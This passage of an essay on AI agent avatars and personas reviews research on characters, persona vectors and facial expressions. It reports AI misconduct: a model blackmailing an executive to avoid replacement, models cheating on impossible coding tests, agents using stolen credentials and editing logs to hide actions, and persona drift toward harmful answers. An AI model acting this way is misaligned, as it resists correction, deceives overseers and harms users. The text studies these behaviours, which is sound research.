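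The comparison with money also limits the argument. Toy banknotes do no damage, because nobody takes them for real ones. Muse's default cartoon, Jolly, is closer to a toy banknote than to a forgery, and even a photorealistic avatar isn't counterfeit to the user who chose it from a menu. The people who might be deceived are those the agent deals with on its user's behalf. If an agent haggled over a used car on a video call, with a generated face and a human name, the seller might well believe they were talking to a person. Once such calls became common, sellers would suspect real buyers too, including those who had never used an avatar.

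In a passage that Wadler (2023) reproduces in a blog post, Dennett also argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that powerful companies and governments could use counterfeit people to control attention by exploiting fears and anxieties. Even an avatar clearly labelled as a machine could do some of this, but so can a news feed or an advertisement. This part of his argument therefore supports limits on manipulation in general and gives no particular reason to object to faces.

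Eric Schliesser (2023), another philosopher, calls Dennett's essay alarmist in *Counterfeit digital persons*. That criticism seems fairer to the prediction that counterfeit people could destroy human freedom than to the narrower point that strangers can't tell whom they are dealing with. Dennett did not object to all humanlike descriptions of machines. Under his best-known idea, the intentional stance, it makes sense to treat a chess program as wanting to win if this helps to predict its moves. An operator can likewise think of an agent as wanting to find a cheap ticket without being fooled about what it is. Disclosure laws, which require a label but allow the imitation, are milder than the ban he proposed.

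### Qualities that users infer

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* is a survey that DeepMind researchers published in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It warns that people who talk to a system with humanlike language may assume that it has other human qualities, such as a stable identity, empathy and rational reasoning. In one example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the system offers to try, then asks when the anxiety occurs. A therapist might ask the same question, so the user may suppose that the system could also recognise an emergency.

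The users in this account know that they are talking to a machine. The researchers cite earlier work on "mindless" anthropomorphism, the same kind of automatic social response that Reeves and Nass described. They warned that people would come to trust a system blindly and act on false information that proper oversight would have caught. Part of the warning is out of date, because a user who credits a current model with the ability to reason is now often right. But a humanlike manner was never good evidence of that ability, since an avatar can be just as warm when it quotes the wrong fare.

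Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, focused on a different inference, that the machine has feelings. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned against "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness but has no inner experience. His central worry, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that many people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights, welfare and even citizenship.

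Suleyman lists eight ingredients of such a system: fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims to have experiences, a sense of self, apparent motives of its own, the ability to set goals, and autonomy. The list does not include a face, and he mentions appearance only in passing, when he imagines a system that learns to recognise itself in pictures. He writes that the fewer approvals a system needs, the more it will seem to be a conscious agent. If he is right, a Muse user may strengthen the illusion more by letting the agent act without asking than by replacing a cat with a human figure.

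He proposes that AI present itself only as AI and never claim emotions such as shame or jealousy. He also wants designers to build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits, possibly as a legal requirement. An avatar could create such a moment by leaving the screen while the agent works, which would also give the user a clear view of the browser.

In September 2026 Suleyman turned from how AI systems present themselves to how companies train them. *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) criticises Anthropic for training its model, Claude, on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. When Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, he argues, its words are a predictable result of the training and not evidence of an inner life. This point is reasonable whatever one thinks about machine consciousness, but he also states flatly that AIs are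 not conscious, although he accepts that the science is unsettled. If he is wrong, a rule that suppresses every sign of experience would make the mistake harder to discover. The Los Angeles Times adds that Microsoft competes with Anthropic and is also one of its biggest customers, and that Suleyman has said he wants to eliminate this spending.

An unsuitable face can lead people to underestimate a machine as well as overestimate it. In the same essay, Suleyman describes about 1,200 AI agents instructed to maximise their score on a benchmark. They built a message board to coordinate, used stolen credentials to reach the open internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. People who saw such a system presented as a cheerful cartoon might easily underestimate its abilities.

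### Mico, a face that isn't human

Two months after his first essay, Suleyman introduced a release of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that gave it a face. The character, Mico, was optional and appeared during spoken conversations. Microsoft's *Human-centered AI* (2025) describes it as "expressive, customizable, and warm". Windows Central (2025) calls it an abstract blob that floats around the screen and changes shape. According to ITdaily's *Microsoft Copilot Gives Birth to Clippy’s Baby*, Mico looks sad when the user tells a sad story.

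Mico almost completely avoids Dennett's objection. No one would mistake a floating blob for a person, and Copilot could not use it to pass for one on a video call. It also partly provides the transparency that the British group asked for, since users can see that they are dealing with something artificial. But they can no more tell from a blob than from a human face who is responsible for a bad booking.

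The abstract figure doesn't give users more control either, since its colours reflect the conversation and not the task. If a designer connected the colours to the task, the figure would have a small practical advantage over a human face. People might mistake a worried human look for sympathy, but few have firm expectations about what it means when an abstract figure turns amber.

Mico's design does least to prevent false inference. A blob that looks sad at a sad story suggests sympathy, as a person's expression does, and sympathy was one of the qualities the DeepMind researchers worried about. The sad expression also fits poorly with Suleyman's own advice. He had explicitly ruled out claims of suffering, and Mico made none, but a sad expression is still a display of emotion by a system that he believes has none.

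The rest of the release matters more by his list of ingredients. Copilot gained long-term memory and a personality that Microsoft called "empathetic and supportive". With permission, it could also book hotels and fill out forms in the Edge browser. Microsoft said it was not chasing engagement and that Copilot would sometimes push back on users. Even so, these changes strengthened ingredients on his list, and they did not depend on the blob.

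Mico did not last long in its original role. *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft was retiring it as a core feature, and compared it to Bob, Clippy and Cortana. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, the voice stays and Mico moves to Learn Live, a tutoring mode, where lessons give the character "more to react to". Microsoft gives no usage figures, so the decision is weak evidence that people disliked the character. In ordinary conversation, Mico had mostly the mood to reflect, whereas a tutor's expression can show pupils whether they answered correctly, which is information they can use.

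The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* remarks that Microsoft has spent 30 years adding faces to its software and then removing them. These failures don't all support the same objection, because Clippy interrupted people who had not asked for help, while Mico appeared only when users wanted to talk and could be turned off.

### People anthropomorphise plain text too

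Defenders of avatars can reply that people treat software as human even when it has no face. The computer in the 1994 politeness experiment displayed only text, and the DeepMind warning was about written language. An audience member told Shneiderman in 1997 that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from anthropomorphising it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 21 concerns about humanlike AI into five groups. It gives particular attention to how people describe AI systems, because those descriptions affect what people believe about the systems.

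Shneiderman also objects to human-like wording in text. In 2023, when ChatGPT apologised that it could not help with a request, he suggested that it should instead state that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to answer such requests. This wording removes the "I" and names the company. In a New York Times article excerpted by FlowingData, he calls the wish to make machines seem human a "zombie idea" that won't die. His alternative sounds stiff, and many users would probably find it tiresome in a long conversation, but it shows that a product without a face can still fail his test of responsibility.

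The reply does little to weaken the argument about control, which depends on whether users can see and direct the work. It does show, against Dennett, that a ban on realistic faces would be too narrow, since an AI's email can also pass for a person's. But until recently a live face-to-face conversation was good evidence that someone was there, and convincing video removes that check.

The reply is strongest against the claim that faces are the source of false inferences. If plain text is enough to suggest empathy, a company that removes the avatar will leave much of the problem in place. A face may still add to the problem, and experiments on trust are more direct evidence of how much than the arguments are. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) found no overall verdict in the literature for or against humanlike design. Much depended on whether designers disclosed what might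 mislead, whether the design suited the setting, and whether users knew they were taking part in make-believe. The reviewer who named his Muse "boo" and turned it into a cat presumably knew this, but someone who turns to the same agent late at night about an unpaid bill may not.

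## The view that the avatar shows a character, not the machine

Defenders and critics of humanlike avatars have mostly argued about whether a human face suits an AI agent. A third view is that the avatar shows a character, whose lines a language model writes much as a novelist writes dialogue. Anthropic tells users that they are "talking not to the AI itself but to a character". A human face can depict a character accurately, so this view doesn't rule out human avatars. But an operator who knows the character may still not know what the agent will do when given a browser and a credit card.

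### What "the agent wants this" can mean

Suppose an agent with a cartoon face recommends the 7:40 train to Boston over the 9:15, and the user says, "It wants me to arrive early." If "it" is the avatar, the remark means only that the face looked keen, because the system computes the expression from the speech. If "it" is the character, the remark describes a preference like that of a person in a novel. The character may be a worrier, for example, who will probably suggest an early taxi too. If "it" is the model, the remark would mean that training has left the network with a tendency to pick early trains, perhaps because people who rated its bookings complained more about lateness than about early alarms. Whether a model can want anything in a fuller sense is disputed.

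The face, the personality and the model can each change while the other two stay the same. If the user swaps the cartoon for a photorealistic woman, the agent still recommends the 7:40 for the same reasons. If the user rewrites the personality description to turn the worrier into a relaxed night owl, the agent may recommend the 9:15 instead. If the company replaces the model overnight, the user sees the same face and personality the next morning, but the agent may read fare rules better or worse than before. A new model could affect the booking more than a new face or personality, and the user cannot see that the model has changed.

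*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of characters with the same build. Their answers were equally accurate but differed in tone, humour, framing and completeness. The difference in completeness is less obvious but matters more. For example, a breezy character might quote the right fare but leave out that the ticket is non-refundable.

The character a machine plays can also affect whether people think it is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Alan Turing's 1950 game, in which a judge messages a person and a machine at the same time and tries to pick the person. They recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to convince the judge that it was human, and in some games it was also told to play a young, introverted person who knows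 internet culture and uses slang. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time with this character and 36 per cent without it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent.

The same network produced both of GPT-4.5's results, so the difference came from the prompt. Judges most often cited the style of the messages or the flow of the conversation as the reason for their choices, and those who knew more about language models were not consistently better at the game. An impression based on style and flow is weak evidence of how well the model reads a fare table.

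In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network of AI agents and rotated the models that played each character. They took the characters' profiles from Moltbook, a real network for such agents. In runs with four models, the model explained 31.7 per cent of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts drew, and the character explained only 5.6 per cent. Each model also remained recognisable across characters. A classifier could identify the model from its wording 92 per cent of the time, and the character 33 per cent of the time. However, the profiles were short, and popularity on a social network is very different from a task such as booking trains, so the relative influence of model and character may be quite different in other tasks.

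### Role players without a fixed part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) wanted a way to keep using everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" about chatbots without crediting the machine with a human mind. They start from the fact that a language model takes a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. To make a chatbot, developers begin the text with a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample exchanges, and the conversation follows. The most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say, so the model tends to produce that.

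The user's messages then become part of the script, so users can change the character without meaning to. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told one user that it loved him and threatened others. Rejected lovers and rogue computers are common characters in the stories that models learn from, and when a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, a model may well continue it.

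An actor usually prepares one part in advance, whereas a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may never settle on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object.

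An agent that explains why it chose the 7:40 could be doing the same thing by composing a reason that fits the choice. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden record of the object would solve the problem in their game. Likewise, an entry Muse made in its activity record before the booking is better evidence of the agent's reasons than the character's later explanation.

Shanahan and colleagues use "simulator" for the model together with the process that picks each word, and "simulacra" for the characters it produces. A simulacrum can have goals in the way that Hamlet has them. They argue that the simulator has no goals and no authentic voice that a clever user could bring out, because it is "role-play all the way down".

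Their account also suggests a way to investigate a false answer, which is to generate it several times. The answers will vary if the model is making something up, but stay much the same if it is playing an honest character with outdated information. A deceptive character may also be consistent with one listener, but it has to adjust its lies to what each listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A user can detect the lies by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

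Role play can still cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues stress that an agent with access to a bank account moves real money whichever part it plays. They were writing mainly about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. They warned that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down with that further training. Consumer agents normally run on models trained this way.

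### An assistant that training selects

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to these further-trained models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a vast range of real and fictional characters. In the second, developers reward good replies in conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the second stage mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. The Assistant is therefore much more stable than the changing characters in the 2023 account, and people can predict its behavior by thinking about its personality.

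Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Other researchers had found that a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers to simple programming requests also began to say it wanted to harm people. The two behaviors have little technical connection, but a person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the wider change didn't appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

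The theory also explains some odd mistakes. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending-machine business, the model promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that builds its Assistant largely out of human characters might easily say this. A photorealistic avatar could even show the blazer, but the model still couldn't deliver the order in person.

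### The friendly mask

A popular cartoon shows the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a friendly mask. It suggests that the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while this suits them. Shanahan and colleagues reject this view for base models because they think there is nobody behind the characters. Marks and colleagues treat it as one end of a range. The other end is the "operating system" view, in which the model runs the Assistant as a computer runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. These views have different implications for what an operator can learn from the character.

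| View | What is behind the character | What the character forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | A simulator without goals | Conduct for as long as the conversation supports the part |
| Operating system | A simulator without goals, slightly modified by training | Nearly all conduct, apart from the model's mistakes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | Conduct at a given moment, but not which character comes next |
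| Masked alien | A mind with goals of its own | Ordinary conduct, but perhaps not conduct in extreme or unfamiliar situations |

The router is the least familiar of these. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth as he knows it, but the user would still be misled. An avatar would show the same face for both characters, so it would not reveal the switch.

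One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin, and had it continue writing as the user. Heads meant that Claude would solve a dice problem, which it likes doing, and tails meant that it would plan the poisoning of a city's water, which it doesn't like. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many such prompts, the version without assistant training gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the model were purely a simulator, the Assistant's preferences should not have affected what it wrote as the user. The result fits a model with preferences of its own, but it also fits a model in which the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's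 behaviour the character explains.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *ANIMASK*. They had six models take over the characters partway through 40 stories. At each of 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's action with what the same model did when given only the character's name, location and factual memories, without the personality. In about three in four decisions, the model's default was already something the character might do. The personality changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. In about one in six, the model held back where the character would have pressed on. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with anyone achieving a goal.

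The models portrayed their characters well in interviews during the stories, averaging between 87 and 96 out of 100 for staying true to them. But a high interview score did not predict that the personality would influence the model's choices more. The default in this study is the trained assistant, which suggests that a personality added by prompt is rather like a costume. If a user gives an agent the manner of a daring pirate, the underlying assistant is probably a better guide than the pirate to how the agent will handle a risky purchase.

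### Finding the character inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word. These are its activations, and researchers can look among them for a direction that corresponds to a personality trait. Chen and colleagues did so in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects replies that display the trait and replies that don't, and takes the difference between the average activations:

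v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor how far the activations lie along v without changing them. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found such vectors for evil, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for making things up. Each vector caused the matching behaviour, and prompts and training data moved models along the same directions.

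Vectors for whole roles can have a similar effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic and a judge, to reduce sycophancy. The best ones reduced it 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built vector did in the Gemma model, and 98 per cent as much in the Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors in a very small test of 16 facts.

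Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped many more characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts per role, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles varied most ran from fantastical figures such as bards to professional ones such as reviewers. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. They defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average across all roles. When they pushed one model away from the Assistant along this axis and asked for its name, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

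Models also moved along the axis without being pushed. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The further a model was from the Assistant, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The correlation is moderate because some of the other characters are harmless. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

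To limit the drift, they set a minimum position on the axis, τ, and corrected the activations h at several layers of the network:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it. If the position is below τ, the formula moves it up to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. In the two models Lu and colleagues tested, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

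The drift is a problem for avatars because the face doesn't change when the character does. A user who books a train and later stays up talking about an unpaid bill sees the same face both times, but the advice about the bill may come from a character that has drifted from the one that booked the train.

These measurements also bear on what, if anything, has the desires we attribute to an agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes that a character is a stable region of activations with a coherent set of dispositions. A model as a whole behaves too inconsistently to be explained by one set of beliefs and desires, but a settled character such as the Assistant might be consistent enough. If that is right, "the agent wants this" makes most sense as a statement about the character.

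### Desperation that doesn't show in the text

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

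The team then tested whether the vectors affected the model's behaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. It did so in 72 per cent when the team raised the "desperate" vector, and never when they raised the "calm" vector. The team used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail.

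In another experiment, more relevant to avatars, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could pass in full. It could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. As the researchers moved the "desperate" vector from strongly suppressed to strongly raised, cheating rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. In one task, the model had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. With desperation raised, it calmly noted that the test lists were regular sequences, applied a shortcut formula and checked only ten of up to 100,000 entries. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear sign of desperation in what it wrote. Lowering the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but it filled the text with capital letters and exclamations.

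The expression of an avatar like Muse's follows its speech, so nothing would make it look desperate if the words are calm. A worried user could watch its face throughout the task and see only a competent professional.

The researchers produced this state artificially, so the experiment does not establish how often it occurs in normal use. The "desperate" vector did become more active without intervention when tests kept failing, and when Claude noticed during a long coding session that it was using up its token budget. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

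They warn against training models to hide negative emotion, because a model might keep the internal state and learn to conceal it. Marks and colleagues have a similar worry about assistants trained to say they have no emotions. This concern is so far a prediction from theory, but it is a problem for Suleyman's proposal that AI systems should never claim emotions, and for any company that wants its avatar always to look cheerful.

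### When to take the character at its word

How far to believe the character depends on what it is talking about. Its account of how it usually handles a routine task is fairly safe to believe, since practical requests kept the models in Lu's experiments close to the Assistant. How close a reply was to the Assistant also depended much more on the user's latest message than on how close the model had been before, so a user who needs something booked after a long personal conversation would do well to ask for it in plain, specific terms.

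A character's description of its own personality is weaker evidence than its behavior. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites studies which found that the traits models report often didn't match the way they behave. The characters in *ANIMASK* did well in interviews whether or not their personalities affected their choices. An avatar that introduces itself as careful may only be playing a careful person well, so the user would learn more from its past bookings.

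A promise is most reliable when something other than the character enforces it. When Muse says "I won't buy anything without asking you", the promise is believable because the agent doesn't control the consent check on purchases. But "I'll keep an eye on the price" depends only on the model's own tendencies. A user who is counting on the cheaper fare can check the record of planned tasks to see whether the agent has scheduled another search.

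## Whether people can read an agent's intentions from its avatar

People judge from a face whether someone is confident, stuck or hiding something, and users will probably try the same with an avatar. How well this works depends on how closely the avatar's behaviour follows what the agent is trying to do. Roboticists studied this problem with robot arms well before companies gave language models faces, and their reasoning also applies to facial expressions.

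### Legible and predictable motion

Legibility is how well an observer can infer an agent's goal from what it shows or does. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Imagine a robot arm reaching towards two cups that stand side by side, and a person who wants to know as early as possible which one it will pick up. If G is a possible goal and b is the behaviour so far, the observer's belief follows Bayes' rule:

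P(G | b) ∝ P(b | G) P(G)

P(G) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before the arm moved, and P(b | G) is how probable this movement would be if the robot had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each cup, then scales the results so they add up to one. Dragan and colleagues based P(b | G) on how efficient the movement was. People expect a robot to act rationally, so a roundabout movement seems less probable than an efficient one.

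Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, so P(b | G) is high. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out, preferably early on, so P(G | b) is high for the right goal. Some invented numbers show how the two differ. If the arm heads straight for the left cup, the first half of the reach looks much like a reach for the right cup, so P(b | G) might be 0.5 for the left cup and 0.4 for the right. If both cups were equally probable at the start, the observer is only 56 per cent sure that the robot wants the left one. If the arm instead swings wide to the left, which few people would expect, P(b | G) might be 0.1 for the left cup and 0.01 for the right, and the observer is 91 per cent sure. The wide swing is less predictable than the straight reach but more legible, and experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties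 can conflict.

Exaggerating a movement makes its purpose clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents an algorithm that makes a robot depart from the expected path to show its intent more clearly, and tests the results on people with no experience of robots. The exaggeration made the robot's intent easier to read as long as the departure stayed within a set bound. Beyond that bound, the movement confused people, and they became less confident that they knew what the robot was trying to do. An avatar that exaggerates every stage of a booking could confuse users in the same way.

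In her 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan reports that legible and predictable motion improved people's work with a robot and their trust in it. She also extends the method to deception. A planner can use the same mathematics to find the movement that most strongly suggests the robot is reaching for a cup other than its real target.

For an agent that works in a browser, the order of its steps is the closest equivalent to the movement of a reaching arm. An agent booking a train ticket behaves predictably when it opens the rail company's home page, but this doesn't reveal its choice because it would start there for any train on any day. If it sets the date before loading any results, a user watching the browser can notice within seconds that it has chosen the wrong Friday. The agent may buy the same ticket either way, but setting the date early gives the user more time to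 stop it.

### What a smile is worth

The rule works for faces too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks correctly, so the prior probability of success is 0.8. Its avatar smiles at the end of 90 per cent of its tasks, whether they succeeded or failed. A user who sees the smile can then conclude:

P(success | smile) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.8

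The smile has told the user nothing. If the avatar smiles after 90 per cent of successes but only 10 per cent of failures, the result is different:

P(success | smile) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

The two avatars smile equally often after a success and differ only in what they do after a failure. For someone supervising the agent, a missing smile is more useful than a smile because it shows which tasks to check. In 100 tasks, the second avatar would not smile after 26, and a user who checked only those 26 would find 18 of the agent's 20 failures.

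This assumes that the agent knows when it has failed. If it books the wrong Friday without noticing, an avatar designed to show the result honestly will still smile. The last row below assumes that the agent notices only half of its mistakes.

| Avatar | Smiles after success | Smiles after failure | Probability of success, given a smile | Failures that a missing smile would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
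| Cheerful whatever happens | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 2 of 20 |
| Follows the result | 90% | 10% | 0.97 | 18 of 20 |
| Follows the result as the agent sees it | 90% | 50% | 0.88 | 10 of 20 |

When an agent notices a failure, it can say so, and a regretful face on its avatar adds little. Users most need help with failures that the agent hasn't noticed or doesn't mention, and after these the avatar will usually still look pleased.

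Users also have to know how the avatar behaves, which few could learn without long experience. If they assume that its smile depends on the result, but it smiles whatever happens, they will expect about one failure in every 37 smiles when the actual rate is one in five.

### What players inferred from an opponent's face

Some of the best evidence that people draw conclusions from a computer's face comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 40 people at the University of Southern California played 25 rounds against an animated man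 named Ethan. Participants received $10, and each point they scored improved their chances in a $100 lottery.

Both versions of Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move, but their expressions differed. The first version smiled when both players had cooperated and looked regretful when he had defected while the participant cooperated. The second version swapped these two expressions. Participants cooperated in 44.6 per cent of rounds with the first version and 23.8 per cent with the second. The difference was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because individual players varied widely.

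De Melo and colleagues explain the result with a theory they call reverse appraisal. An appraisal is a judgement of how an event affects one's goals and who is to blame, and different appraisals produce different emotions. Someone who sees both the event and the emotion can work backwards to the goals. A smile after mutual cooperation suggests that the player wants to cooperate, while the same smile after a betrayal suggests that the player wants to win. Dragan's formula applies the same reasoning to movements instead of expressions.

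If the theory is right, the face matters only for the information people take from it, and a sentence with the same information should work equally well. To test this, the researchers asked 926 people online to imagine the first round of a game. Each person saw Ethan react with a facial expression, a line of text, both or neither, and then rated how likely he was to cooperate next time on a scale from 1 to 7. For joy the text was "I like this outcome", and for regret it was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it".

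| Outcome and reaction | Neither | Face only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

The text had much the same effect as the face, and showing both had little more effect than showing one. Neither made a difference in the third row, perhaps because people had already learned what they needed to know from the betrayal. These answers concern an imagined game, but they suggest that a user who can read "I couldn't confirm the booking" doesn't also need to see a worried face.

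A larger experiment, with 1,256 people, paired each of the game's four outcomes with joy, anger, sadness, regret and a neutral face. No expression consistently raised or lowered expectations of cooperation, because its effect depended on the outcome it followed. Both players see the result of each round, so they can work out what a smile is about. But a user whose agent is working in the background sees the smile without the event that prompted it, and the event is usually what they want to know about. They may not be able to tell whether the agent is smiling because it found a cheap fare or because they made a joke.

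The experiments don't show that people read Ethan correctly. In the first one, his strategy was the same whichever expressions he showed, but participants inferred a difference. Ethan repaid cooperation with cooperation, so participants who cooperated less because of the competitive face probably missed points they could have earned. Seeing how he actually played over 25 rounds didn't cancel the effect of his expressions. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* proposes a formal account of how people in this game use a player's moves and expressions together to infer how much that player cares about the other's score. Accurate expressions would help people who reason this way, but misleading ones would pull their conclusions away from what the moves alone would support.

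People can reasonably rely on each other's expressions, since a person's smile comes partly from the same feelings that guide their choices. Ethan's smiles came from a table that set his expression according to the outcome of each round and had no effect on how he chose his moves. A company could write such a table for commercial reasons. When Ethan showed regret after a betrayal, people's expectation of cooperation rose from 3.21 to 4.63, although the regret did not affect his later moves. An avatar that looks sorry about booking a ticket for the wrong Friday may likewise persuade the user that the agent will be more careful next time, but that expectation has no basis unless the agent has changed how it checks dates.

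### Displays that follow the machine's state

A designer can avoid this problem by letting the machine's actual state control the display. Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested such a design in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*. Their robot, Leonardo, had an expressive face and body but did not speak. It stood behind a table with three coloured buttons. Each participant had to teach it the buttons' names by pointing and talking, then get it to switch them all on.

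Leonardo made real mistakes. Its cameras sometimes missed a pointing gesture, for instance when long sleeves hid the skin colour the software was set to detect, and its speech recogniser sometimes misheard. With half the participants, the robot showed these problems as they happened. It looked at the button that, according to its software, the person was pointing to, and it shrugged with a puzzled face when it couldn't interpret a sentence. With the others, it looked straight ahead until just before it acted, and nodded or shook its head only to answer a direct question.

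The team analysed video of 18 people, nine in each group. Those who saw the informative behaviour averaged 101 seconds and three errors per session, compared with 175 seconds and six errors for the other group. The time gap was widest in sessions with more than four errors, which averaged 118 seconds in the first group and 401 in the second. If Leonardo missed a pointing gesture, people in the first group saw at once that the robot wasn't looking at the button. People in the second group found out only when they asked for the button by name and the robot didn't recognise the name.

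Leonardo's gaze was a good signal that the robot had registered a pointing gesture, because it would rarely look at the right button otherwise. The gaze also revealed failures that the robot hadn't detected. When Leonardo missed a gesture, the participant could see that it wasn't looking where they had pointed. An avatar that smiles at the end of a task can't reveal such failures, because a smile doesn't indicate what the agent has recorded as done.

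The groups were very small, and the first group's robot also blinked and shifted its weight to seem alive, so the useful signals were not the only difference between the groups. In the questionnaire, people in the first group reported understanding the robot better, though this difference was significant only on a one-sided test. They did not rate the interaction as more effective, even though they had finished much sooner. People may therefore be poor judges of whether a display is helping them, and studies that rely only on opinions could miss a real benefit or report one that doesn't exist.

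Participants in both groups tried to get information from the robot's eyes, whether or not the robot was designed to provide it. Those with the uninformative robot often looked confused when it didn't follow their pointing, and often made an effort to look into its eyes to see whether they would respond. Breazeal and colleagues warn that people will probably draw the wrong conclusion when a humanlike cue doesn't match the internal state they associate with it.

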